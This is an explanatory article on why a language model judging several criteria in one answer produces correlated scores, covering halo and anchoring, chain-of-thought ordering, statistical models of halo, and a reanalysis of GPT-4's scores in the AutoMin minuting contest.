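# Correlated scores when a language model judges several criteria in one answer, and what chain-of-thought prompting changes

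## How a language model scores several criteria at once

A judge model is a language model prompted to score the quality of a text, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer. Meeting minutes can read well and still leave out what the meeting decided, so an evaluator may want separate scores for content and language. The cheapest way to get them is to ask for both in a single answer. Scores produced this way tend to rise and fall together, sometimes far more than the scores people give to the same texts. Some of this correlation may be accurate, since careful writers often do several things well, but some may come from the way the model produces the numbers.

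### Why people use judge models

Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of judge models, notes that these measures are fast but give low scores to good summaries that use different words, and do poorly on open-ended tasks. The survey writes the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate texts C and returns a result R. The result may be a score for each text, a ranking, or a choice of the best, and scoring is the most common. Developers also use the results to train new models, so a fault in the scores can affect those models too.

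Human raters can judge open-ended text, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made an early systematic study of using language models as judges instead. They found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Those were preferences between two chatbot answers, so the figure is weak evidence of whether a judge can score fluency separately from content. Since then, according to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), research has shifted from validating judge models to describing how they fail.

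### Four criteria and one set of minutes

A criterion is one named quality to score. Meeting minutes are a useful example because people and language models have both scored them on the same criteria. *Overview of the Second Shared Task on Automatic Minuting (AutoMin)* (Ghosal, Bojar and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for programs that turn a meeting transcript into bulleted minutes. Human annotators scored the minutes on adequacy, fluency, grammaticality and relevance, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the organisers also tried GPT-4 as an automatic scorer. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the next round kept the same four criteria.

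Suppose a software team meets for an hour. It decides to postpone the launch of a booking system from March to June, because payments keep failing, and it gives one engineer the job of repairing them. It also goes through some test results and hears that a translation is ready. An invented set of minutes reads:

The team reviewed the latest test results. Pages now load twice as fast as in January. Priya has finished translating the help pages into Czech. Tomas will find a room for the next meeting.

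A careful human might score them like this.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Do the minutes cover the main topics? | 2 | They omit the postponement, its cause and the repair |
| Fluency | Is the text coherent and readable? | 5 | Every line is clear |
| Grammaticality | Is the grammar correct? | 5 | There are no errors |
| Relevance | Do the minutes stick to what mattered? | 4 | Two of the three points deserve a place; the room does not |

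Adequacy and relevance are easy to confuse. Shinde and colleagues compare adequacy to recall, the share of the important things that made it into the minutes (here two out of five), and relevance to precision, the share of the minutes that is important (two out of three). Another careful rater might still give relevance a 3 because minutes without the main decision hardly capture the important content, and the organisers' wording allows that reading. Fluency and adequacy, however, should clearly get very different scores on these minutes.

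### One prompt or four

Joint scoring means asking for the scores on all criteria in one prompt and one answer:

> Below are a meeting transcript and its minutes. Score the minutes from 1 to 5 for adequacy, fluency, grammaticality and relevance. Reply with four numbers.

Separate scoring uses one prompt and one answer for each criterion. The evaluator sends the following, then starts afresh with a new prompt for each of the other three:

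> Below are a meeting transcript and its minutes. Score the minutes from 1 to 5 for fluency only. Reply with one number.

The AutoMin organisers' simple prompt is an example of joint scoring. It contains a short definition of each criterion and a request for four scores from 0 to 10. It is called the AFGR prompt, after the criteria's initials.

Joint scoring is attractive mostly because it uses fewer input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Shinde and colleagues estimate that a one-hour meeting takes around 20,000 tokens, so scoring four criteria in separate prompts would take about 80,000. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) notes that separate calls can become infeasible for tasks with long inputs and many labels.

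Published advice differs on whether to score criteria together or separately. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses as its example of an effective judge prompt one that collects eight scores in a single answer, rating two responses on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats separate scoring as primary, citing earlier recommendations to judge each criterion alone.

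### Why one score can depend on another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

In a joint answer, then, the model computes the fluency score with the adequacy score already in view. If x stands for the prompt, including the transcript and the minutes, and A, F, G and R for the four scores in the order of writing, the probability of a whole set of scores is

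P(A, F, G, R | x) = P(A | x) · P(F | x, A) · P(G | x, A, F) · P(R | x, A, F, G).

When each criterion is scored separately, no factor includes the earlier scores, so the fluency score depends only on its own prompt. In an invented example, a model might give the same booking-system minutes a 5 for fluency with probability 0.9 when fluency is the only question, but with probability 0.6 when it has just written a 2 for adequacy.

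The formula permits this dependence without requiring it. A model could give the same probabilities for fluency whatever came before, and only an experiment can settle whether it does. Stureborg and colleagues raise the possibility that a score on one quality carries useful information about another, but they also worry that earlier scores will bias later ones. The first score in a joint answer cannot depend on the scores after it, which the model has not yet generated, but it might be affected by the other criteria named in the prompt.

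### Where the reasoning stands

The same mechanism applies to sentences. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason in steps as part of the scoring, which is meant to improve the result. The steps can help only in a reasoning-first answer, where the model writes its analysis before the score and can draw on it. In a score-first answer, the explanation can only justify a number the model has already written.

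Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared giving reasons before the score with giving them after it, using 25 sets of dialogues with known faults and a scale on which 10 meant severe problems. One 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. The averages from a later version of GPT-4 hardly differed (7.54 against 7.69). Order can therefore shift a score, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones, so their result doesn't show which order gives better scores. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that analysis before rating did better on 85% of its evaluation metrics, and that ratings written first did not always fit the reasons given after them.

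A prompt called chain-of-thought can still make the model give its scores before its reasoning. The AutoMin organisers' 2025 chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to list the main points of the minutes, with evidence from the transcript, before scoring. But it also restricts the output to a single structured record in which the four scores come before the justifications. *BoRP* (2026) has a similar prompt, whose numbered steps put the rationale before the score but whose output format puts the score at the start of the line. The paper calls this prompt "Score-then-Reason", which matches the output format. Unless a model can reason outside the requested output, it can't write out the steps before it gives a score.

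Prompts that ask for reasoning first can also arrange several criteria in different ways. The model may write all its analysis and then give all four scores, or it may discuss and score adequacy before moving on to fluency. In the second layout, the model discusses fluency before scoring it but after scoring adequacy, so the adequacy score may already bias that discussion towards a similar judgement.

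Many current models can reason before they write the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's reasoning models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before they respond, and developers cannot read these tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that such reasoning is text the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. A prompt that asks for the score first therefore no longer guarantees that the model scores before it reasons. The number that opens the visible answer may follow pages of hidden analysis, which may include draft scores for all four criteria. Evaluators cannot always turn reasoning off; GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, reject requests for no reasoning. Reasoning may also be on by default. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* left the setting unchanged in its main runs, so the OpenAI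 and Google judges reasoned at the default level, medium.

### The halo effect

People worried about correlated scores long before language models existed. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, which drew partly on army officers' ratings of their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. He concluded that raters had formed a general opinion of each man and let it colour their judgement of every quality, like a halo. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, similarly defines the halo effect as the influence of a general attitude towards a person on the ratings of specific abilities. In 1981 William Cooper titled a review of the subject *Ubiquitous Halo*. The term now also covers cases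 where a rater's view of one quality affects the scores for others.

A halo effect would lower the fluency score for the booking-system minutes to 3 because they leave out the decision, or raise the adequacy score to 4 because they read well. Some human raters avoid this better than others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that crowd workers rating news summaries on four criteria scored them almost as if they were a single criterion, while experts and two judge models distinguished between them much more. A high correlation between criteria does not by itself prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that, for essays, the correlation mostly reflects real abilities that go together.

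In a halo effect, an overall impression of a text influences its score on each criterion, which could happen as easily in four separate answers as in one joint answer. In anchoring, a score moves towards a number already visible in the prompt or the answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for anchoring by giving a model the same budget decision twice, once on its own and once after a question that mentions a figure such as 87%. When a model scores several criteria in one answer, its earlier scores are visible and could act as anchors. Scoring each criterion in a separate answer removes those numbers but not any overall impression of the text.

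### Measuring correlation and agreement

Research in this field relies mostly on three statistics. As an example, a human scores the output of four programs that write meeting minutes 1, 2, 3 and 4 for adequacy, and a judge model scores it 2, 4, 3 and 5.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Here r = 0.80.

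Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four programs make six pairs, and the judge reverses one of them (the second and third programs), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, which is 5/6 or 0.83 in this example. Guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of about 0.5 but would give about 0 on the other two statistics, so a pairwise accuracy of 0.6 shows much weaker agreement than a correlation of 0.6.

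None of the three requires the scores to match. The judge in the example gives the human's exact score to only one program in four. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns against equating correlation with matching labels. It found correlations between judge models and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.

Pearson's r also has two uses here. It can measure how strongly one rater's scores on two criteria correlate (between-criteria correlation), such as a judge's adequacy and fluency scores over a hundred sets of minutes. It can also measure agreement with humans on one criterion, such as the correlation between the judge's adequacy scores and a person's. A change of prompt could lower between-criteria correlation without raising agreement with humans, for example by adding random noise to every score. Two questions about judge models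 therefore need separate answers. Does joint scoring create dependence between criteria that the texts do not account for? And does reasoning before scoring reduce that dependence, or bring the scores closer to human ones?

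## What a correlation between criteria can and cannot show

One judge scored 137 aviation cadets in one of Thorndike's sets of ratings. Intelligence scores correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, according to *Procedures in employment psychology*. Thorndike inferred a halo effect because such figures seemed too high. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, objected that this was an appeal to common sense. Two ratings may correlate because the qualities are alike or because of the way the rater works, and one rater's scores can't separate the two explanations. This also applies to a judge model whose adequacy and fluency scores correlate at 0.8.

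### Where the correlation comes from

Some of the correlation between criteria usually comes from real overlap between the qualities being judged. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, use the traditional name "true halo" for this part and "illusory halo" for the part that raters add. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, describe high correlations between criteria as normal in language testing.

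The definitions of two criteria can also nearly coincide, as those of adequacy and relevance do for meeting minutes. Even when the definitions differ, a rater who is tired or does not know the guidelines may treat the criteria as the same. The halo effect can also produce a correlation, starting from either a general impression of the text or one striking feature. The general impression seems to matter most for human raters. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) report in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* that it explained halo errors better than either a striking feature or a failure to tell the criteria apart.

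In joint scoring, the rater may also anchor on scores already in the answer. Scores on all criteria will also rise and fall together, even if the rater makes no mistakes, when some texts come from very good programs and others from very bad ones.

Psychologists struggled for decades with the mixture of true and illusory halo in ratings. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed that applied researchers stop using halo measures as outcomes, because the measures mixed the two.

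### A model with numbers

A simple model shows how the sources combine. Suppose each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

- the true quality of the text on that criterion, with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely values spread from text to text) and a correlation of 0.3 with the true quality on any other criterion;
- an overall impression of the text, with variance h, which adds the same amount to its score on every criterion;
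- noise, with variance e, which differs at random from score to score.

Two scores for the same text share the impression and some of the true quality, but not the noise. Their correlation is

r = (0.3 + h) / (1 + h + e).

With no impression and no noise, r is 0.30, the true correlation. If the impression varies as much as the quality (h = 1), r is 1.3/2, or 0.65. If h = 4, r is 4.3/5, or 0.86.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the correlation. With h = 1 and e = 1, r falls to 1.3/3, or 0.43, though the halo effect is as strong as before. With e = 2.33, r is back at 0.30, the correlation between the true qualities, and the scores look free of halo. If e is larger still, the scores are less correlated than the true qualities. Researchers have found this pattern in human ratings and called it negative halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two sets of data and concluded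 that it can arise when raters have an ordinary halo effect but are also inaccurate.

Noise alone may therefore explain a lower correlation. Evaluators can check by scoring the same texts twice. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures the stability of an automatic score this way. In the model, two runs on the same criterion correlate at (1 + h)/(1 + h + e), which is 0.67 when h and e are both 1. Dividing 0.43 by 0.67 gives 0.65, the correlation without noise. This correction assumes that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the next. A joint answer may break that assumption, because an adequacy score that is high by chance can raise the fluency score that follows it.

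Anchoring can produce almost the same correlation as an overall impression. If a judge with no overall impression and no noise moves its fluency score a third of the way towards the adequacy score it has just written, the correlation between the two scores rises from 0.30 to 0.64, compared with 0.65 for the judge with h = 1. An experiment that hides or changes the earlier score can distinguish these two judges, which a table of correlations can't do.

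### Pooling good and bad systems

Now suppose that the minutes come from many programs, some good at everything and some bad at everything. Let this common gap add a variance of 3 to every true quality. For a judge that makes no errors at all,

r = (0.3 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.83.

The gap between programs has the same place in the formula as the judge's overall impression, so a correlation of 0.83 could come from a strong halo effect or from an accurate judge scoring programs of mixed quality. Among the minutes of any one program, r is still 0.30. Evaluators can therefore remove the gap's effect by computing the correlation separately for each program, or by subtracting each program's average before pooling. Correlating the programs' averages instead raises r to 0.99, because averaging 25 sets of minutes per program cancels out most of the differences between individual texts.

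### Which human scores to compare with

Accurate human scores for the same texts would show the same 0.83, so a judge model's correlations need a human baseline. The result can depend on which humans provide that baseline. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* measured how similar each group's scores were across criteria, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The average over the six pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd workers and 0.05 for the experts. The averages for the two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, were 0.10 and 0.06, so the models appear to distinguish between the criteria much better than the crowd workers did, but only about as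 well as the experts.

Averages can also hide which criteria receive similar scores. The experts' scores for coherence and fluency had an alpha of −0.17, but Gemma 3's had an alpha of 0.53, the highest of any pair it scored. Alpha also differs from a correlation because it treats differences in level as disagreement. If a rater always scored fluency two points above coherence, the two sets of scores would have a perfect Pearson correlation but a low alpha.

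The correlation also depends on how many raters' scores are averaged. In the model, a single human rater with h = 1 and e = 1 produces a correlation of 0.43. If three such raters form unrelated impressions of a text, averaging their scores reduces both noise and impression, and r falls to 0.38. If all three react to the same feature of the text, averaging reduces only the noise, and r rises to 0.56. An evaluator who compares one run of a judge model with an average of several people may therefore be measuring an effect of averaging.

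Eckes and Jin note that human scores may also contain halo, even when the raters are experts. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* used videotapes to vary how strongly the true qualities were correlated. Only extreme differences in the true correlations reliably changed the correlations in people's ratings. So even if a judge model's correlations match those of human raters, both may be wrong.

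Scores that pile up at the top of the scale also distort correlations. In SummEval the median expert score for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, so on most texts it could not vary with the other scores. If underlying fluency and coherence follow bell curves and correlate at 0.65, recording only whether fluency reached the top mark, as it does for 86% of texts, lowers the correlation to about 0.42. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched the experts' fluency score on only 13% and 25% of the summaries and mostly scored lower. Their fluency scores therefore had more room to vary with the others, so a higher correlation than the experts' would not have shown a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske considered a range that is narrow on one criterion and wide on another a greater danger than a narrow range on all of them.

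### The Campbell and Fiske test

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods, as independent of each other as possible, and comparing all the correlations. For judge models, the methods can be the model and a human rater. Their scores on the same criterion should have a correlation clearly above zero. The judge's fluency scores should also correlate more strongly with human fluency scores than with human adequacy scores, and ideally more strongly than with the judge's own adequacy scores. The criteria that correlate most strongly in the human scores should also do so in the judge's scores.

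The model shows what the comparison adds. In this table the human scores capture the true qualities exactly.

| Judge | Its fluency and its adequacy | Its fluency and human fluency | Its fluency and human adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impression, no noise | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Impression (h = 1) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Strong impression (h = 4) | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Impression and noise (h = 1, e = 1) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
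| No errors, but texts from good and bad programs | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Gives the average of the two true qualities as both scores | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The judge in the last row can't distinguish fluency from adequacy, yet its fluency scores agree better with human fluency scores (0.81) than those of the judge with a moderate impression (0.71). A developer who looked only at this agreement would choose it. Comparing its fluency scores with human adequacy scores reveals the fault, because they agree just as well.

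A language model's scores for separate criteria may not distinguish between those criteria. Bannò and colleagues asked three language models to score 140 essays, most of them by learners of English, and found that a single overall score could match human scores on specific criteria about as well as scores requested for those criteria. Human raters can also fail to separate criteria. In a 1956 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, peers rated 166 people for intelligence and effort. The intelligence ratings correlated at 0.46 with both an objective measure of intelligence and an objective measure of effort, although the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10 with each other.

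Xiao and colleagues applied the test to SummEval, using GPT-4 as the judge with G-Eval, which prompts for one criterion at a time. The scores from the coherence prompt had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the experts' coherence scores, but 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance scores. Anchoring on other criteria's scores cannot explain this, because none were visible to the judge. However, the study compared only 17 summarisation systems, which make 136 pairs, so a difference of 0.10 in tau amounts to ordering about seven pairs differently. Gaps in overall quality between the systems could also have raised all three figures. The experts hardly separated coherence from relevance either. A single expert's scores on the two criteria correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, not far below the 0.69 to 0.81 between different experts' scores on the same criterion.

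### Residual halo

Another approach is to estimate what each score should have been and study what is left over. The usual tool is a Rasch model, which describes the odds of a score k against the score just below it:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = text quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − difficulty of step k.

Once a researcher has estimated these quantities from all the scores, the model gives an expected score for every text, rater and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, usually divided by the predicted spread. Suppose a rater's expected scores for a set of minutes are 3.1 for adequacy and 3.4 for fluency. Scores of 2 and 5 leave residuals of −1.1 and +1.6 before division, which suggests that the rater distinguished the two criteria. Scores of 4 and 4 leave +0.9 and +0.6. Residual halo is the correlation between the residuals on two criteria, averaged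 over all pairs of criteria. It is high when a rater who scores a text above expectation on one criterion tends to do so on the rest.

The result depends heavily on whose scores go into the fit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the residual halo of the same trained human raters was 0.00 to 0.26 when the fit included only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included language models. The difference may be partly arithmetic. A common fitting method estimates each text's quality so that the text's residuals add up to zero. If the fit includes only one rater, that rater's four residuals for a text must add up to zero, so their average correlation has to be around −0.33 however strong the halo effect is. If the fit includes many raters, only the total across all of them must be zero, so one rater's residuals can all be high together.

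The model can also underestimate or overestimate halo. If all raters share an impression of a text, the fit counts it as text quality and removes it from the residuals. But a single number for quality cannot describe minutes with good language and poor content, so residuals for two language criteria may correlate because the text really is strong on both. *Control of Halo Error* (1985) made the related objection that an earlier statistical correction could remove true differences along with the halo.

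Eckes and Jin tried a model designed instead to identify raters who treat every criterion as equally difficult. For one set of essays from a German language exam, it flagged three of twelve raters but fitted the scores no better than the ordinary Rasch model.

### What reasoning should change

If the model writes its reasoning before its scores, a chain-of-thought prompt could weaken or strengthen the dependence between criteria. For the booking-system minutes, a model might write that the postponement is missing, which bears on adequacy, and that every sentence is clear, which bears on fluency. Each score then has its own evidence, so the overall impression should matter less. But the model might instead write that the minutes miss the main decision and would be of little use to the team, and then give four scores that all follow this verdict. In that case the correlation should rise.

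Reasoning may also change the noise. Starting from a judge with h = 1 and e = 1, and again with exact human scores, the model gives these results:

| What the reasoning does | Between-criteria correlation | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Removes the impression (h = 0) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Strengthens the impression (h = 4) | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Removes the noise (e = 0) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
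| Adds noise (e = 4) | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Agreement with human scores can improve or worsen whether the correlation between criteria rises or falls. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found, in tests on dialogue, that more detailed prompts made judge scores more consistent and that adding chain-of-thought prompting improved consistency further. If reasoning only removed noise, the correlation between criteria would rise and the scores would move closer to human ones.

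## Correlation tables from evaluations in use

The organisers of the 2023 AutoMin contest concluded that GPT-4 had barely distinguished between the four criteria. Human scores for minutes from the same programs provide a small baseline for checking that claim.

### How AutoMin collected its scores

The English test set had twelve new meetings, mainly about technical projects. Ghosal and colleagues had three annotators judge the minutes of nine. An annotator matched each line of the minutes to the part of the transcript it summarised, scored the line on the four criteria, and scored the minutes as a whole from 1 to 5.

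With the AFGR prompt, GPT-4 scored the minutes that seven programs wrote for all twelve meetings on a scale from 0 to 10. Several transcripts were too long even for a version of GPT-4 that accepts 32,000 tokens, so the organisers had an older model label each speaker's turn as filler or content, then cut the filler. As a result, GPT-4 and the annotators worked from slightly different transcripts.

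The organisers also tried a second prompt, GPT-ART, to score adequacy, relevance and topicality. In this prompt, adequacy is whether the sentences of the minutes represent conclusions visible in the transcript, relevance is how well the minutes sum up the main idea, and topicality is whether they cover topics discussed in the meeting. All three are about content, so a high correlation among them is less surprising than one between adequacy and grammaticality.

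These are the average scores for adequacy and relevance, with GPT-4's from the AFGR prompt:

| Program | GPT-4: adequacy | GPT-4: relevance | Humans: adequacy | Humans: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 4.58 | 5.00 |
| davinci-003 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 3.78 | 4.47 |
| Zoom-long | 7.83 | 7.83 | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Darbarer | 7.58 | 7.58 | 3.14 | 4.67 |
| Synapse | 7.42 | 7.42 | 3.50 | 4.11 |
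| NTR | 7.08 | 7.25 | 2.94 | 3.44 |
| Team Iterate | 6.58 | 6.75 | 4.06 | 4.58 |

GPT-4's average scores for adequacy and relevance are identical for five of the seven programs. The annotators distinguished between the two criteria. They thought Darbarer's minutes left out a lot but mostly kept to what mattered, and ranked the program sixth for adequacy and second for relevance. GPT-4 ranked it fourth for both.

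### GPT-4's correlations and the annotators'

Shinde and colleagues later published correlations for the 2023 scores, using individual meetings as data points. Every pair of GPT-4's criteria correlated above 0.8, while the highest correlation among the human scores was 0.81, between adequacy and relevance. GPT-4's scores for that pair correlated at 0.97, and its scores for adequacy and fluency correlated at 0.87.

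Ghosal and colleagues instead compared the programs' averages, which make the human scores look much less distinct. On the English project meetings, adequacy and fluency correlated at 0.97 across the programs. Part of the rise from at most 0.81 to 0.97 is an effect of averaging that would appear with any set of good and bad programs. The human 0.97 is therefore not comparable with GPT-4's 0.87, which comes from individual meetings.

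The published averages for the seven programs that GPT-4 scored allow a comparison on equal terms:

| Pair of criteria | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and fluency | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Adequacy and grammaticality | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Adequacy and relevance | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Fluency and grammaticality | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Grammaticality and relevance | 0.85 | 0.95 |

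The correlations of adequacy with grammaticality and relevance are much higher for GPT-4 than for the human annotators. The correlation between adequacy and fluency, which looks like the most obvious sign of a halo effect, is no higher for GPT-4 than for the annotators.

However, these correlations come from only seven programs. If the programs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the human correlation of 0.55 between adequacy and grammaticality would run from about −0.34 to 0.92, which includes GPT-4's 0.88. Leaving out NTR, which the annotators placed last on every criterion, lowers the human correlation to 0.23 and raises GPT-4's to 0.94. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the human correlation of 0.95 between grammaticality and relevance largely to two programs, NTR and Synapse. Across all three of the contest's test sets, that correlation was 0.58.

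Grammaticality is a particular problem because nearly all the minutes were grammatical, so the annotators' averages run only from 4.58 to 5.00. GPT-4's averages cover a similarly narrow range once both scales are adjusted to the same length, so the narrow range alone does not explain why its correlations are higher. Noise in the human scores might explain it. Each human average is based on nine meetings, and the standard errors reach about 0.2, as large as most of the differences between programs, so the human correlations with grammaticality could be too low. Several independent evaluations of each meeting would have shown how noisy the scores were, but the budget did not allow them.

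### Which human score does each GPT-4 score predict?

The pairwise accuracies that Ghosal and colleagues published are enough to run the Campbell and Fiske test. GPT-4's fluency score, for example, should predict human fluency ratings better than it predicts human adequacy ratings, and better than GPT-4's other scores predict human fluency ratings. Seven programs make 21 pairs, so each pair accounts for 4.8 percentage points of accuracy.

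| Automatic score | Human adequacy | Human fluency | Human grammaticality | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 adequacy | 61.9% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 fluency | 52.4% | 66.7% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 grammaticality | 52.4% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 relevance | 61.9% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 61.9% | 81.0% |

GPT-4 mostly fails. Its adequacy score predicts human relevance better than human adequacy, and its grammaticality score predicts human fluency (71.4%) better than its fluency score does (66.7%). The rows for adequacy and relevance are identical because GPT-4 ranked the seven programs in the same order on both criteria, so they provide no information beyond those rankings.

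Each of these failures comes down to a single pair, though. The grammaticality score ordered 15 of the 21 pairs of programs as the human fluency ratings did, and the fluency score ordered 14 that way. A random ranking of the seven programs would get at least 15 pairs right about 12% of the time. Agreement this weak can hardly show which human criterion each score follows.

ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, did far better on adequacy, ordering 18 of 21 pairs the way the human scores did. A random ranking would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, but ROUGE-1 was also the best of fourteen automatic scores, which makes a lucky result more likely. Its result still shows that the human adequacy ranking was predictable, so noise in the human scores can't fully explain GPT-4's 61.9%. But ROUGE-1 is a poor judge of a single set of minutes. Shinde and colleagues report that its correlation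 with the human scores for individual meetings was only about 0.3.

The accuracies also call for caution because they don't quite fit the averages published in the same paper. The annotators' averages for adequacy and fluency order only two of the 21 pairs differently, so no automatic score's accuracy should differ by more than two pairs between those columns, but ROUGE-1's differs by four. The accuracies may come from a different selection of meetings.

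Recalculating from the published averages makes GPT-4 look better at ranking programs and worse at telling the criteria apart. Its adequacy score agrees with the annotators' adequacy score on the order of 14 pairs of programs, with their fluency score on 16 and with their grammaticality score on 17. Much of the disagreement comes from Team Iterate, whose minutes the annotators ranked third for adequacy and GPT-4 ranked last. Without that program, GPT-4's adequacy score agrees with the annotators' adequacy score on 12 of 15 pairs, and with their fluency and grammaticality scores on 14 each.

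GPT-4 does better against the annotators' scores for individual lines, averaged by program. Its adequacy score agrees with their adequacy score on 81.0% of pairs and with their fluency score on 76.2%. Its fluency score agrees with their fluency score on 81.0% of pairs and with their adequacy score on 71.4%. Both scores therefore agree more with the human score for the same criterion, as the test requires, although the grammaticality score again predicts human fluency best, at 85.7%. Ghosal and colleagues considered the line scores less useful than those for whole minutes, because many lines look flawless when judged separately.

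### Did GPT-4 ignore the criteria?

GPT-4's average scores for each of the seven programs were highest for grammaticality, lower for fluency and lower still for adequacy. The annotators' averages for these three criteria follow the same order for every program. Ghosal and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 "essentially ignored the specific quality it should be evaluating" is therefore too strong, because a judge that ignored the names of the criteria would not produce these differences. However, a judge could produce them without examining each text closely, by scoring grammar higher than coverage by default.

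The evidence supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4 hardly changed its ranking of the programs from one criterion to the next. This is fairly clear for adequacy and relevance, since the human scores vary enough on both to show that some programs, such as Darbarer, do well on one and badly on the other. It is uncertain for grammaticality. The annotators' ranking also changed little between adequacy and fluency.

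The correlations also don't identify the cause. GPT-4 may have copied its earlier scores, since the AFGR prompt names adequacy first and relevance last. The GPT-ART prompt offers a partial check because its scores come from separate answers. Across the seven programs, AFGR fluency correlates at 0.89 with GPT-ART adequacy, although GPT-4 couldn't see either score when it wrote the other. Anchoring could still explain this, because the AFGR fluency score may have followed the AFGR adequacy score, which correlates at 0.94 with GPT-ART adequacy.

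The scores may also be correlated because GPT-4 prefers certain programs. It ranked its own minutes first and those of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, second. The annotators also rated GPT-4's minutes very highly, but they ranked davinci-003 fourth for adequacy. If GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own, that could raise the scores on all four criteria at once.

The human scores also have faults. In one meeting, two people discussed possibly failing a computer science course, and a program wrote that both had failed, an error the annotators missed. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that polished text made the annotators less attentive, which would be a halo effect in the human baseline. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have judged fluency and grammar more carefully than the annotators, who were not native speakers. If so, GPT-4 would have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed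 with them on those two criteria.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

In many evaluations, a judge model gives an overall verdict as well as scores on separate criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studies such judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge compares the two answers to each question on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with instructions not to mix the criteria. For each criterion, it writes a brief justification and then chooses one of five results, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considers how much each criterion should matter for the question and gives an overall verdict on the same scale.

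Feuer and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether the five criteria behave like five separate measurements. The method looks for a smaller number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the scores. Unrelated criteria would each need their own factor. If every pair correlated at 0.93, a single factor would account for about 94% of the variation, and the five scores would be nearly redundant. All four judges they compared showed this pattern, and most of the correlations between factors were above 0.93.

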